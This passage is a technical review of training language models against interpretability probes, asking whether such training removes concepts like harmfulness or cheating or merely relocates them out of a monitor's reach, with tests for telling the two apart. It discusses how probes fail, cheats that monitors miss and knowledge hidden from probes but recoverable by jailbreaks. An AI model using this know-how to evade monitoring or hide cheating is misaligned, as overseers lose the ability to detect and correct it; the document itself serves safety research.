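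What the training objectives reward probably explains this, though none of these experiments tested that explanation directly. In the small network, the task rewarded use of the concept, and with frequent deletions the network could keep using it only through a nonlinear code. The penalties on language models reward a low score. Training can lower the score by shifting the activations, by moving the difference between harmful and harmless texts to another direction, or by making the model write harmless answers. None of these changes requires the classes to have equal averages, so a linear encoding can survive all of them.

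Updating the probe does not change this, because Libon and colleagues did not penalise the model on the labelled texts they used to refit the probe. Elazar and Goldberg, by contrast, adversarially trained their encoder to make the classifier fail on labelled tweets, which penalises every encoding that the classifier can use.

The rest of the network may also make a linear encoding more likely. The layers above the probe learned to use linear features before this training began, and the KL term penalises changes to the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. Those layers would have to learn to decode a new nonlinear code, while a linear encoding in a nearby direction would require much smaller changes. If this explanation is right, the results depend on the objectives and the length of training, and may not hold for a language model trained to make every refitted linear probe fail.

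### Recognising harmful text and producing it

Most of the fresh probes in these studies used texts that the trained model had not written. The harmfulness probes used answers from an existing labelled dataset, and the cheating probes used attempts by the starting model. The experimenters ran the same texts through the model before and after training and fitted a new probe each time. A high score therefore shows that the trained model's activations still distinguish harmful text from harmless text, but it does not show that the model still tends to produce harmful text.

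A model could stop writing harmful answers and still need to represent harmfulness, for instance to understand a news report or decide how to respond to a request. In one example from Libon and colleagues, the trained Llama answered a dangerous request with a dessert recipe. A newly trained probe rated the recipe benign on average, but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The recipe was harmless, and the probe may simply have reacted to a word that often occurs in harmful texts.

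A probe can score perfectly on the sycophancy test without detecting whether the model itself gives in to users. Fel and colleagues used templates to build pairs of replies, one that gave in to the user with an opening such as "I stand corrected" and one that held firm with an opening such as "I disagree". The probe read the activations on these words, which came before the letter of the answer, so it would succeed on any model that distinguishes an apology from a disagreement.

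For honesty, the fresh probes were least informative on MASK, the benchmark where behaviour had improved. Libon and colleagues fitted them on a separate collection of honest and dishonest answers. The probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on held-out examples from that collection, but on MASK they scored only 0.73 for the starting model and 0.69 to 0.72 for the trained ones. Training barely changed how well the probes worked, but they would have been poor monitors of honesty on MASK both before and after it.

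The toxicity experiments come closer to testing production because Wehner and Fritz designed their probes to read responses as the model generates them. But they say they cannot determine whether preference training removed toxic reasoning or only made the outputs harmless.

A better way to test whether the old behaviour is still available is to try to bring it back, for example by supplying the opening words of a compliant answer and letting the model continue. Fel and colleagues did this with several versions of Mistral, including one trained without a probe to imitate its own answers that a judge model ranked least harmful.

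| Training of Mistral 7B | Harmfulness, ordinary request | Harmfulness, opening supplied | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Imitation of its least harmful answers | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Updated probe, attached | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Difference of means on a frozen copy, detached | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.84 |

After imitation training, the original probe worked as well as before, but supplying a few words brought back most of the harmful behaviour. Training with an attached score made the original probe unreliable, yet the behaviour mostly did not return. Whether a probe still works after training is therefore a poor guide to whether the old behaviour remains.

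Libon and colleagues tried to restore harmful answers by deleting the direction that produces refusals. This raised the harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76 in the standard Llama 3 8B, but changed it by at most 0.07 in the models trained against updated probes. Those models rarely refused, so there was little refusal for the deletion to remove. Libon and colleagues caution that their attacks were not adapted to this kind of training, and a better attack might still restore the harmful answers.

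## The argument that training against a probe must hide the concept

The results on language models bear on an older argument that a model trained against a probe will keep the concept and hide it. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts leads partly to more aligned thoughts and partly to unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, raised the same worry in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He argued that developers should train on a model's outputs and never on the tools used to inspect it, because such training would teach the model to defeat the tools. Wehner and Fritz describe the worry as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

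Neither essay lists its premises, but the argument needs three:

1. Training finds the cheapest way to lower the probe's score.
2. Changing how a model encodes a concept is cheaper than changing what the model does.
3. The task goes on rewarding the concept, so the model keeps it.

If all three hold, training moves the concept out of the probe's reach, and the probe stops being informative.

Yudkowsky's own claim is weaker, since he expects training against a probe to both reduce misbehaviour and damage the probe. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, an essay in favour of training on model internals, accepts his claim but points out that it doesn't specify the relative size of the two effects. One method might greatly reduce misbehaviour and barely damage the probe, while another might do the opposite.

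### The cheapest way to lower a score

Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to how much a small change in it would lower the loss. It therefore lowers a score through whichever changes reduce it most for a given movement of the parameters. Training can lower an attached score by changing the activations behind an answer, but it can lower a detached score only by making answers with bad scores less frequent.

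*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* bases its main objection on this. If a model makes 32 attempts at a task and an accurate probe flags 16 as cheating, nearly all of the other 16 are honest. Very few will have escaped because something in the model made the probe fail, so training mostly makes honest attempts more frequent.

This describes the start of training, and the few misses can matter more later. Suppose 50% of attempts are honest, 47.5% are cheats that the probe catches and 2.5% are cheats that it misses. If training maximises a reward $R$ under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy gives an attempt $\tau$ the probability

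$$\pi^*(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Let the probe's penalty be heavy enough to eliminate the caught cheats. The share of missed cheats then depends on how much more they earn than honest attempts.

| Extra reward for a missed cheat | Weight $\beta$ of the KL penalty | Missed cheats after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 4.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 12% |
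| 1 | 0.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 88% |

No gradient passes through the probe here. A detached score still fails if cheating pays well and the KL penalty is weak.

The probe can miss a cheat because of the cheat's wording or because the model now represents cheating differently. The same parameters produce the answers and the activations, so the activations drift as the answers change. If the drift lowers the scores of some cheats, those cheats get more reward and become more frequent. Reading the answers with a frozen copy of the model prevents this. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* accordingly ranks an attached score as the riskiest set-up, then a detached score, then a frozen copy. The original probes in the last section did worst after training with attached scores, as expected from this ranking.

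The essay ranks a proposal by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes as safer still. Byrnes accepts the argument for language models but denies that it holds for every learning system, citing human compassion as a counterexample. People feel bad when they believe that a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. Some part of the brain must therefore turn a belief into a reward signal, much as a probe does, yet people usually still know that the friend is suffering. Byrnes argues that this is because people learn beliefs and desires separately. Beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong, while rewards change only desires, so the reward signal doesn't directly corrupt the belief that triggered it.

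Byrnes concedes that training could still teach the model to evade the alarm indirectly. If the model happens on a deceptive plan that does not set off the alarm, the reward will make such plans more common. He considers the design worth studying but does not claim that it would work. The design would also be hard to build from a language model, because the same parameters determine both what the model predicts and what it does.

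### The price of a new encoding

A model can change how it encodes a concept without changing its outputs. Suppose one layer starts multiplying its activations by an invertible matrix $A$, and the next layer multiplies them by $A^{-1}$ before using them. The outputs stay the same, but the probe's weighted sum is now $w^\top A h$ instead of $w^\top h$, so the probe may fail. Cheating, by contrast, may involve computations all over the network. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that gradient descent can rotate one representation much faster than it can rebuild those computations, and therefore predicts that training against the probe's score will fail.

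The comparison between the two options also depends on how often the model already behaves well. Suppose it gives a harmful answer with probability $p$ and a harmless one otherwise, and that the harmful answer has a hinge penalty of 4 and the harmless one has none. The expected penalty is $4p$. Its slope is $4p(1-p)$ with respect to the log-odds of the harmful answer and $p$ with respect to that answer's score.

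| Probability of the harmful answer | Slope for changing behaviour | Slope for changing the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

If a model almost always answers harmfully, training has few harmless answers to reinforce, so most of the pressure is on the activations. These slopes are only part of the comparison, since the parameters may affect one quantity more strongly than the other.

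Encoding and behaviour are also less separate than the premise implies, because later layers use the activations that the probe reads. In Libon and colleagues' updated-probe runs, for instance, a penalty that acted only through the activations still made harmful answers much rarer.

Updating the probe makes it harder for the model to avoid the penalty by re-encoding the concept, because the penalty returns whenever the updated probe finds the concept again. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) applies the same idea to an eraser, in a network that encodes data for transmission and should not reveal a private attribute. The encoder can learn to represent the attribute in a form that a frozen LEACE eraser doesn't remove, so the method refits the eraser every five epochs on recently collected activations. It uses a separate eraser for each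 label of the main task, and predictions of the private attribute stay near chance even when the system applies the eraser for the wrong label.

But raising the loss for one kind of encoding can leave another kind with the lowest loss. In the small residual network, refitting the probe very often led to a product code that linear probes could not read. This resembles Nanda's fear that regular refitting will produce models that are hard to probe at all. Libon and colleagues' language models showed little sign of this problem, though the training runs were short and used a fixed set of examples to refit the probe.

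Nanda also compares how hard the alternatives are. He expects gradient descent to take the path of least resistance. If a model can do well at its task only by breaking the developer's intervention, the intervention has to be extremely robust. If the model can also do well by behaving as intended, the intervention only has to be harder to break than the intended behaviour is to learn.

Some participants in the debate therefore think the risk depends on how well the probe captures the computation behind the misbehaviour. Some probes read only a by-product of that computation. In Pythia-70M, for example, deleting the direction that revealed memorised text hardly affected the model's ability to recite it. A model could change such a by-product without losing much performance. If later layers rely on the signal that the probe reads, changing it would disrupt the model's computation, at least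 until those layers adapted. On this view, a developer should be able to explain why the signal is harder to change than the misbehaviour, and proponents suspect few can.

### What the task rewards

A task can reward a concept in two ways. It can reward the model for showing the concept in its output, as when cheating on a puzzle earns full marks. Or it can require the model to represent the concept, as when a chatbot has to recognise harmful requests to refuse them. The argument's conclusion that misbehaviour will continue depends on the first kind of reward, but the second kind is enough to keep the concept in the activations.

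Some tasks do not reward the unwanted behaviour. Libon and colleagues used no task loss, so their objective did not reward harmful answers as such. In the linear model by Fel and colleagues, a blocked concept regrows only if it correlates with the task error.

A task can even reward the concept's absence. The hallucination experiment in *Features as Rewards* may be an example. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, a review of when training on internals is acceptable, suggests that the probes in that experiment kept working because honest behaviour was easy to learn. A model can state what it knows and admit ignorance about the rest. The experiment also used a frozen copy of the model to compute the scores, so the task alone may not explain its success.

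Even if the current task is neutral, later training may not be. *Don't You Mean the Most Conditionally Forbidden Technique* compares the process to natural selection. Training for capabilities produces new bad behaviours, training against the probe removes the ones it catches, and the cycle repeats. Suppose each round produces 20 new bad behaviours and the probe misses one. After ten rounds, the model has ten bad behaviours that the probe doesn't detect. This can happen even if no gradient pushes the model to hide anything.

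The post's remedy is for developers to do no further capabilities training after training a model against an interpretability tool. They would also evaluate the version from before it was trained against the tool, trust the new version no more than the old one, and make both equally available.

Any imperfect filter would cause the same selection, including human raters who miss some bad answers. Nanda similarly warns against holding internals to a stricter standard than other training signals. Every signal is a proxy for the behaviour developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid it on internals. His opponents can reply that a probe not used in training might still catch behaviour that raters miss.

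### Moving a concept is not the same as losing sight of it

The argument's conclusion is that training relocates the concept and that developers lose the ability to monitor it. The second claim does not follow from the first. If the concept moves to a new direction and a newly trained probe finds it there, the developer has lost one probe but can still monitor the model.

Most of the language-model runs in the last section ended this way. Attached scores often ruined the original probe, as Mowshowitz's rule would predict for a tool used in training, but fresh linear probes still worked. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues present their results as evidence against a categorical ban on training against probes, and name Mowshowitz as its proponent. The results count against the claim that this training must make a concept unreadable,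 but it still isn't safe to keep using the old probe, because it would indicate success whether the model had improved or the concept had moved.

A working fresh probe also does not establish that the behaviour has improved. In the frozen-probe runs of Libon and colleagues, the training failed at its purpose, but a fresh probe could still reveal the failure.

### Interpretability as a held-out test

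Many critics object on more practical grounds that interpretability should be reserved for checking a finished model. A probe might still expose a model that has learned to look good to its raters, provided nobody has used that probe or anything like it in training.

The dispute intensified when Goodfire, an interpretability company, set out a programme called intentional design, which aims to work out what a piece of data would teach a model and then intervene so that the model learns something else. In a February 2026 essay responding to criticism of this work, Nanda argued that researchers should find out how much such methods damage interpretability tools. He thought developers of frontier models were unlikely to adopt the methods soon because of the engineering effort. Some critics replied that they objected only to selling the methods to those developers, not to the research.

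A probe kept out of the training objective can still influence which model a company ends up with. Suppose the company discards every model that the probe catches and trains a new one until a model passes. Let each new model be misaligned and caught with probability $p_c$, and misaligned but missed with probability $p_u$. The model that passes is then misaligned with probability

$$\frac{p_u}{1-p_c},$$

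as a commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* worked out. With $p_c = 35\%$ and $p_u = 5\%$, this is 7.7%.

Suppose the company instead trains against the probe, and this hides the misalignment in a share $f$ of the models that the probe would have caught and corrects it in the rest. The probability of a misaligned model becomes $p_u + f p_c$, which is higher than before if $f$ exceeds $p_u/(1-p_c)$. In the example, training against the probe is therefore worse if it hides the misalignment in more than 7.7% of those models. The calculation assumes that the company can afford to start again and has no second test. It also treats a model as either wholly aligned or wholly misaligned. The essay's author objects to this because a real model behaves well on some occasions and badly on others.

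Another commenter on the essay suggests using the probe for diagnosis. If the probe's score for cheating starts to rise during training, developers can look for the tasks that reward cheating, fix them and restart from an earlier checkpoint. This removes the incentive to cheat without making the probe part of the reward.

*The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* takes the middle position that training on a measure of a model's internals is acceptable as long as developers keep other, uncorrelated measures for validation. This is fairly easy with probes, because developers can hold back some that were fitted on other data or at other layers, and can fit new ones after training.

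Two measures can be correlated because they miss the same cases. Suppose two probes each miss 5% of harmful answers. If their misses are independent, the second probe catches 95% of what the first misses, but if they miss the same answers, it catches none. Two measures can also both get worse when a developer trains on only one, as the original probes at different layers did in the harmfulness runs by Fel and colleagues.

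Nanda raises a different doubt about the critics' plan: interpretability may not yet be good enough to serve as a test. In February 2026, he did not know of any lie detector he trusted.

### Labels that remain valid after training

A held-out test needs examples whose correct labels the experimenter knows. Labels for harmful text stay correct after training. Instructions for building a bomb are harmful whichever model reads them, so Libon and colleagues could use the same labelled answers before and after training. But whether a statement is deceptive depends on the model that makes it. "The file is empty" is a lie if the model believes the file contains data, and an honest mistake if it believes the file is empty. Training can change what a model believes or why it says something, so an old label may no longer be correct.

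Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such labels are hard to get even before training. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A label of strategic deception is therefore a claim about beliefs and goals, which a false answer alone does not establish.

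One difficulty is telling strategy from habit. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have just learned a response to the name, without aiming to mislead Alice. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. A similar test for a model would vary what it believes about its listener and check whether its answers change accordingly.

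Role-play is another problem. Researchers often elicit deception by putting a model in a fictional scenario, but the model may be following an instruction to play a character. Smith and colleagues give an example from MASK, the benchmark on which Libon and colleagues measured honesty. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a model that contradicts something it said in another conversation may not be lying.

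Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems, which they think are valuable but doubt are enough. An experimenter can label falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, but still has to know what the model believes. Smith and colleagues think labels based on a model's written reasoning are sound for current models but may not remain so. Researchers could also fine-tune models to deceive, or collect cases from ordinary use, but they would still have to establish why a model gave a false answer. Or they could fit a detector on simple cases and hope that it works on complex ones, but they could not check this without labelled complex cases.

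The near-perfect scores of Libon and colleagues' fresh honesty probes come from a dataset in which models had been told to deceive. A probe could achieve the same scores by detecting lies told on instruction, and still miss a lie that a model tells for a goal of its own.

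## How to tell removal from relocation

For a concept such as harmfulness, whose labels stay correct after training, an experimenter can run the same labelled texts through a model before and after training and apply a series of tests. Any one test can give a false positive or a false negative, so the experimenter must consider all the results together. Testing a third model, trained the same way but without the penalty, helps show which changes any fine-tuning would have caused.

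### The original probe

If the original probe still ranks harmful answers above harmless ones, the layer still encodes harmfulness and this probe can still detect it. If the probe misses harmful answers at its old cutoff, the result is harder to interpret, because the scores of both classes may have dropped together. AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff, so it is a better guide than accuracy.

An AUROC far below 0.5, such as the 0.30 in Fel and colleagues' long attached run on Mistral 7B, means that the probe's ranking has reversed. A probe could be wrong that consistently only if the activations still encode harmfulness or something correlated with it.

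Fresh probes can also give reversed predictions. In one small transformer trained with Rupa and Andy's penalty, fresh probes at the last layer were right only 18.9% of the time, so inverting every prediction would make them right 81.1% of the time. Rupa and Andy audited ten versions of this transformer, scoring each by its best probe accuracy at any layer. Allowing inversion changed the result for three versions, all trained with the penalty.

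Inverting a probe's predictions whenever that helps overstates the accuracy of a useless probe. When the classes have equal averages, leaving out one pair at a time can also reverse the predictions. It is safer to fit one probe on a training set, use half of a separate test set to decide whether to invert its predictions, and measure its accuracy on the other half.

### How much a null result can hide

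Suppose a probe scores 0.50. The true AUROC could be somewhat higher, because the score depends on which examples happen to be in the test set. For a probe that has learned nothing, with $n$ test examples per class, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2n+1}{12n^2}}.$$

With 250 examples per class, the standard error is 0.026, so the 95% interval around 0.50 runs from about 0.45 to 0.55.

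| Test examples per class | Standard error | Upper limit after a score of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.61 |
| 250 | 0.026 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.53 |
| 1,600 | 0.010 | 0.52 |

With 250 examples per class, a one-sided test at the 5% level would fail to distinguish a true AUROC of 0.55 from chance about two times in five.

An AUROC of 0.55 is nearly useless for judging a single answer. But if the scores are normally distributed and the answers independent, the average score over 100 answers would distinguish a harmful batch from a harmless one with an AUROC of about 0.90. Whether 0.55 counts as removal therefore depends on whether the developer is concerned about detection from single answers or from large batches.

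The formula accounts only for sampling error in the test set. A fresh probe may also fail because it had too few training examples, so an experimenter can refit it on increasing amounts of data and check whether its score is still rising.

Trying many probes causes the opposite error. With 250 examples per class, the best of 32 independent probes that have learned nothing scores about 0.55 on average. The best-of-all-layers scores in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* are far too high to be explained this way, but a best score of 0.56 would be weak evidence that the concept remains.

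### When the probe does the work

If a newly trained probe succeeds, the concept can be recovered from the layer. But a powerful probe trained on enough examples may learn to compute the concept from other information, such as which words the text contains.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They fitted probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an early language model. They also fitted the same kinds of probe to a control task, in which every word was given a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

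| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging and by more than 20 on the random task, so its advantage on the real task may come from memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity while barely reducing accuracy.

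Selectivity can also change which of two representations looks better. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make words easier to identify. Similarly, if training made individual words easier to identify, a harmfulness probe could keep its score even though the layer represented harmfulness less clearly than before.

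Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks are unnatural because they assign each word a random tag. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control tag never changes, and the best strategy is to memorise the tags and guess the most frequent one for any new word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its part-of-speech accuracy, although other evidence in the paper suggested that it was the most selective probe tested. The paper questions whether control accuracy comes only from the probe, since a layer that clearly identifies each word makes random tags easier for any probe to look up.

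A control works best when it targets the shortcut the experimenter suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but destroys any other link between the activations and the labels. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For harmfulness, the equivalent would be to shuffle the labels within each topic.

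Another baseline is a probe on a different model given the same texts. If fresh probes on the trained model and on a small, unrelated model both score 0.88, then almost any model could probably detect harmfulness from the texts, and the score may mean only that the trained model still encodes the words.

The unrelated model can be an untrained one. Rupa and Andy ran their memorisation probes on a randomly initialised copy of Pythia-70M. Average readability across layers, measured as described earlier, was 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the real model, so more than half of the effect needed no training. Readability in the untrained network peaked at the first layer and had vanished by the last, whereas in the trained network it peaked at layer four.

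### When the probe reads a correlated feature

A simple linear probe can also mislead by detecting features that are correlated with the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly, so that using other features doesn't make the probe more accurate.

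The proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Under mild conditions, a logistic probe trained for long enough on separable classes approaches the same solution. In an invented example, a layer has two coordinates, the first for harmfulness and the second for topic (+1 for explosives, −1 for cooking).

| Answers | Share of their class | Activation | Distance using harmfulness only | Distance using both equally |
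|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, explosives | 80% | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Harmful, cooking | 20% | (3, −1) | 3 | 1.41 |
| Harmless, cooking | 80% | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Harmless, explosives | 20% | (−3, 1) | 3 | 1.41 |

A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies every example correctly with a margin of 1. Giving both coordinates equal weight raises the margin to 1.41, the largest possible, so the maximum-margin probe relies on topic as much as on harmfulness.

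Now suppose training deletes the first coordinate completely. A fresh probe can still use the topic and reaches an AUROC of 0.80. An experimenter could easily mistake this for relocation, although nothing has moved. Testing the probe on explosives answers alone would expose the error, because its AUROC there is 0.5.

The same problem makes a partial drop in probe accuracy hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues trained encoders against an adversary and varied how often the concept's label agreed with the label of the main task. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at about the rate of agreement. If the labels agree 80% of the time, a probe can reach 80% from the main task's features alone, even after perfect removal. But an encoder that still contains the concept's own features can give the same 80%.

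The most direct remedy is to balance the test set, or to use pairs that differ only in the concept, like the paired Waterbirds images of Fel and colleagues. Guerner and colleagues propose a statistical remedy for cases like their "goes" and "walk" example. They split each activation into a part for the concept and a remainder, recombine parts from different texts at random, and have the language model predict the next word from the result. Each lemma then occurs with both singular and plural, so it no longer predicts grammatical number, and the correct erasure scores best. The drawback is that the model must process activations that no real text produces.

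### Other layers and other tokens

If probes fail at the penalised layer but succeed at an earlier one, this shows only that the model drops or re-encodes the concept between the two. If they succeed at a later layer, the concept must have passed through the penalised layer, either in a form that the probes missed or at other tokens.

Swapping activations can separate these two explanations. The experimenter takes the activation at the probed token of a harmful text and puts it in the same place in a harmless one. If the later probe now classifies the harmless text as harmful, the concept reached the probe through that token. If the probe's score hardly changes, the concept probably came from elsewhere.

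Failure to find the concept at any later layer is stronger evidence of removal than failure at one layer, but it covers only the probes and tokens tried. Fel and colleagues warn that their list of encodings is not exhaustive, so their five levels of reader may need additions.

### Does the model use the concept?

Probes measure what a layer encodes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed testing whether the model uses an encoded concept by erasing it and measuring how much worse the model gets at its main task. By this test, properties that probes detected very accurately often did not matter for the model's predictions.

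In the 2025 revision of the method by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, the experimenter confirms that a probe can read the concept, erases it, and confirms that a new probe fails. As a control, the experimenter also removes the same number of random directions. If this lowers performance as much as erasing the concept did, the drop is no evidence that the concept mattered. Finally, the experimenter adds the correct labels back to the erased activations. If performance recovers, the erasure did not destroy much else.

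The table compares INLP and LEACE with mean projection, which finds a direction for each class, from the average of all the other classes to the average of that class, and projects these directions out. It gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94% before erasure.

| Erased concept | INLP (random control) | Mean projection (random control) | LEACE (random control) |
|---|---|---|---|
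| Detailed parts of speech | 15% (5%) | 65% (94%) | 71% (94%) |
| Broad parts of speech | 73% (90%) | 87% (94%) | 90% (94%) |

For detailed parts of speech, INLP fails the control because removing random directions did more damage. It passed in the original experiments, where accuracy was 12% after INLP and 56% after removing random directions, but the reproduction needed more projections. Mean projection and LEACE pass in both rows and do more selective damage. Erasing broad parts of speech with either method lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" by 68 points and didn't lower it on verbs, whereas INLP also lowered accuracy on verbs by about 10 points.

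The last step also favours the newer methods, though less decisively. After grammatical relations were erased, adding the labels back brought accuracy to 97% with mean projection or LEACE and to 87% with INLP. But 97% is higher than BERT's original accuracy, so adding the labels evidently does more than restore the erased information.

A control that removes random directions does not detect when an eraser also removes features correlated with the concept. Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. Applying INLP should then have made no difference, but accuracy on MultiNLI fell to chance whenever the concept and the task were correlated. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier depended on the concept. The control would not catch this mistake because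 random directions would rarely affect the correlated features. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any eraser first on a classifier trained this way.

Erasing a concept without hurting the model's performance can also be misleading, because mean projection and LEACE remove only a linear encoding. The model may be using a product code, which these methods would leave intact.

Changing the concept in the input tests whether a model relies on it without using an eraser. Kumar and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in which the unwanted concept was the length of the text, then altered the length and watched the classifier's predictions. If the predictions change and the edit altered nothing else, the model relies on the concept. If the predictions stay the same, the model does not rely on the concept for those inputs, even if its activations still contain it. The test also showed INLP failing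 partway through the erasure. Accuracy had begun to drop, and changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP was applied.

### Does brief retraining bring it back?

A probe reads the activations that particular texts produce, so it can miss information that is stored in the weights but not used on those texts. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the example of RMU, a method meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge by disrupting its activations on harmful prompts. Probes on the treated models perform poorly, but jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge.

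To check whether a model has lost knowledge or only hidden it, researchers test whether a little training brings it back. But retraining on a fact may simply teach it again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by splitting the forgotten facts into two groups, such as the years of different historical events, so that knowing one group doesn't help the model guess the other. They retrain the model on one group and test it on the other. If the model now gets the facts it wasn't retrained on right, it must have had them all along.

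With Llama 3 8B, they retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157. Their measure is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged other abilities. Most of the knowledge was hidden rather than removed. The rate includes correct guesses. On four-option questions where the original model scored 60%, a model that had lost all of this knowledge would still get 25% right, which is a recovery rate of 42%, well below 88%.

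Many earlier studies counted how many training steps a model needs to relearn the forgotten material itself. Deeb and Roger object that nobody knows what count would indicate real removal. A more recent experiment by Rupa and Andy illustrates this problem. They edited a small transformer to forget a secret, then trained it on the secret, which returned within one to three steps. The unedited model took two steps by the same count.

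If a concept doesn't return after retraining, that is only weak evidence that it was removed. Rupa and Andy retrained the edited model for fifty steps on background text without the secret, and the probability of the secret stayed below 0.3%, even though a probe had separated the secret perfectly in that model all along.

The method is harder to apply to a concept like harmfulness, because harmful answers are not independent of one another. Training a model on instructions for one crime could teach it to help with others. An experimenter could retrain the model on some topics and test it on the rest, but would also need to retrain a comparable model that never had the behaviour in the same way. The result would suggest that some of the original behaviour remained only if the first model relearned it faster or more fully than the second learned it.

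### Three invented cases

The AUROCs below are made up. In each case, a developer trains a model against a harmfulness probe, then tests it on 250 harmful and 250 harmless answers. All four probes scored about 0.90 on the starting model.

| Case | Original probe | Fresh linear probe | Fresh nonlinear probe | Fresh linear probe, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
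| B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

In case A, the concept has been relocated and is still linear. The original probe now does little better than guessing, while a new one works almost as well as the original did before training. The nonlinear probe scores only 0.01 higher, so there is no sign of a nonlinear code. The developer should still check that the new probe works within single topics. Comparing the difference of means before and after training would also help, because the original probe could have failed due to a change in unrelated features while harmfulness stayed in place.

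In Case B, the model seems to encode harmfulness nonlinearly and decode it in later layers. A linear probe succeeds at the later layer, so the model itself has made the concept linearly readable again. A nonlinear probe's success alone would not show this, because the probe might have computed harmfulness from the words. Swapping activations at the probed token would show whether the information passed through that token or came from others. The developer could attribute the nonlinear code to training only by showing that it was weaker, or less used, in the starting model.

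Case C is what removal should look like. The probes worked on the starting model, so the method can detect harmfulness when it is there. Even so, four things remain open:

- The true AUROCs could be as high as about 0.55.
- A different nonlinear probe might succeed, for instance on a product of three features, and so might a probe on other tokens.
- The weights may still hold the knowledge, ready for a jailbreak or some retraining to bring out.
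- Training may have wrecked the layer. If probes for topic or language fail too, the model has lost far more than harmfulness.

Nor do these scores reveal how the model now behaves, since recognising harmful text and producing it are different abilities.

### From results to diagnosis

| Pattern of results | Likely diagnosis | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe's AUROC is unchanged, but it fails at the old cutoff | The scores have shifted and the concept has not moved | A new cutoff fails on further examples |
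| Original probe is far below 0.5; fresh linear probe succeeds | The old direction now ranks the classes in reverse | The reversal disappears within single topics |
| Original probe is near 0.5; fresh linear probe succeeds | Relocation to a new direction | The fresh probe fails within single topics, or only unrelated features have changed |
| Linear probes fail; nonlinear probe and later linear probe succeed | Relocation to a nonlinear code that later layers decode | The later score does not follow a swap at the probed token |
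| Only the nonlinear probe succeeds | A nonlinear trace that later layers do not make linear | The probe does as well on a control task, or fails after a little added noise |
| All probes fail at the layer; later linear probe succeeds | The concept arrives from other tokens | A stronger probe succeeds at the layer |
| Probes succeed only at earlier layers | Removal from this layer onward, for these probes and tokens | A larger test set or a stronger probe finds a signal |
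| Probes succeed; changing the concept in the input leaves the output the same | The model encodes the concept without using it | The output changes on other inputs |
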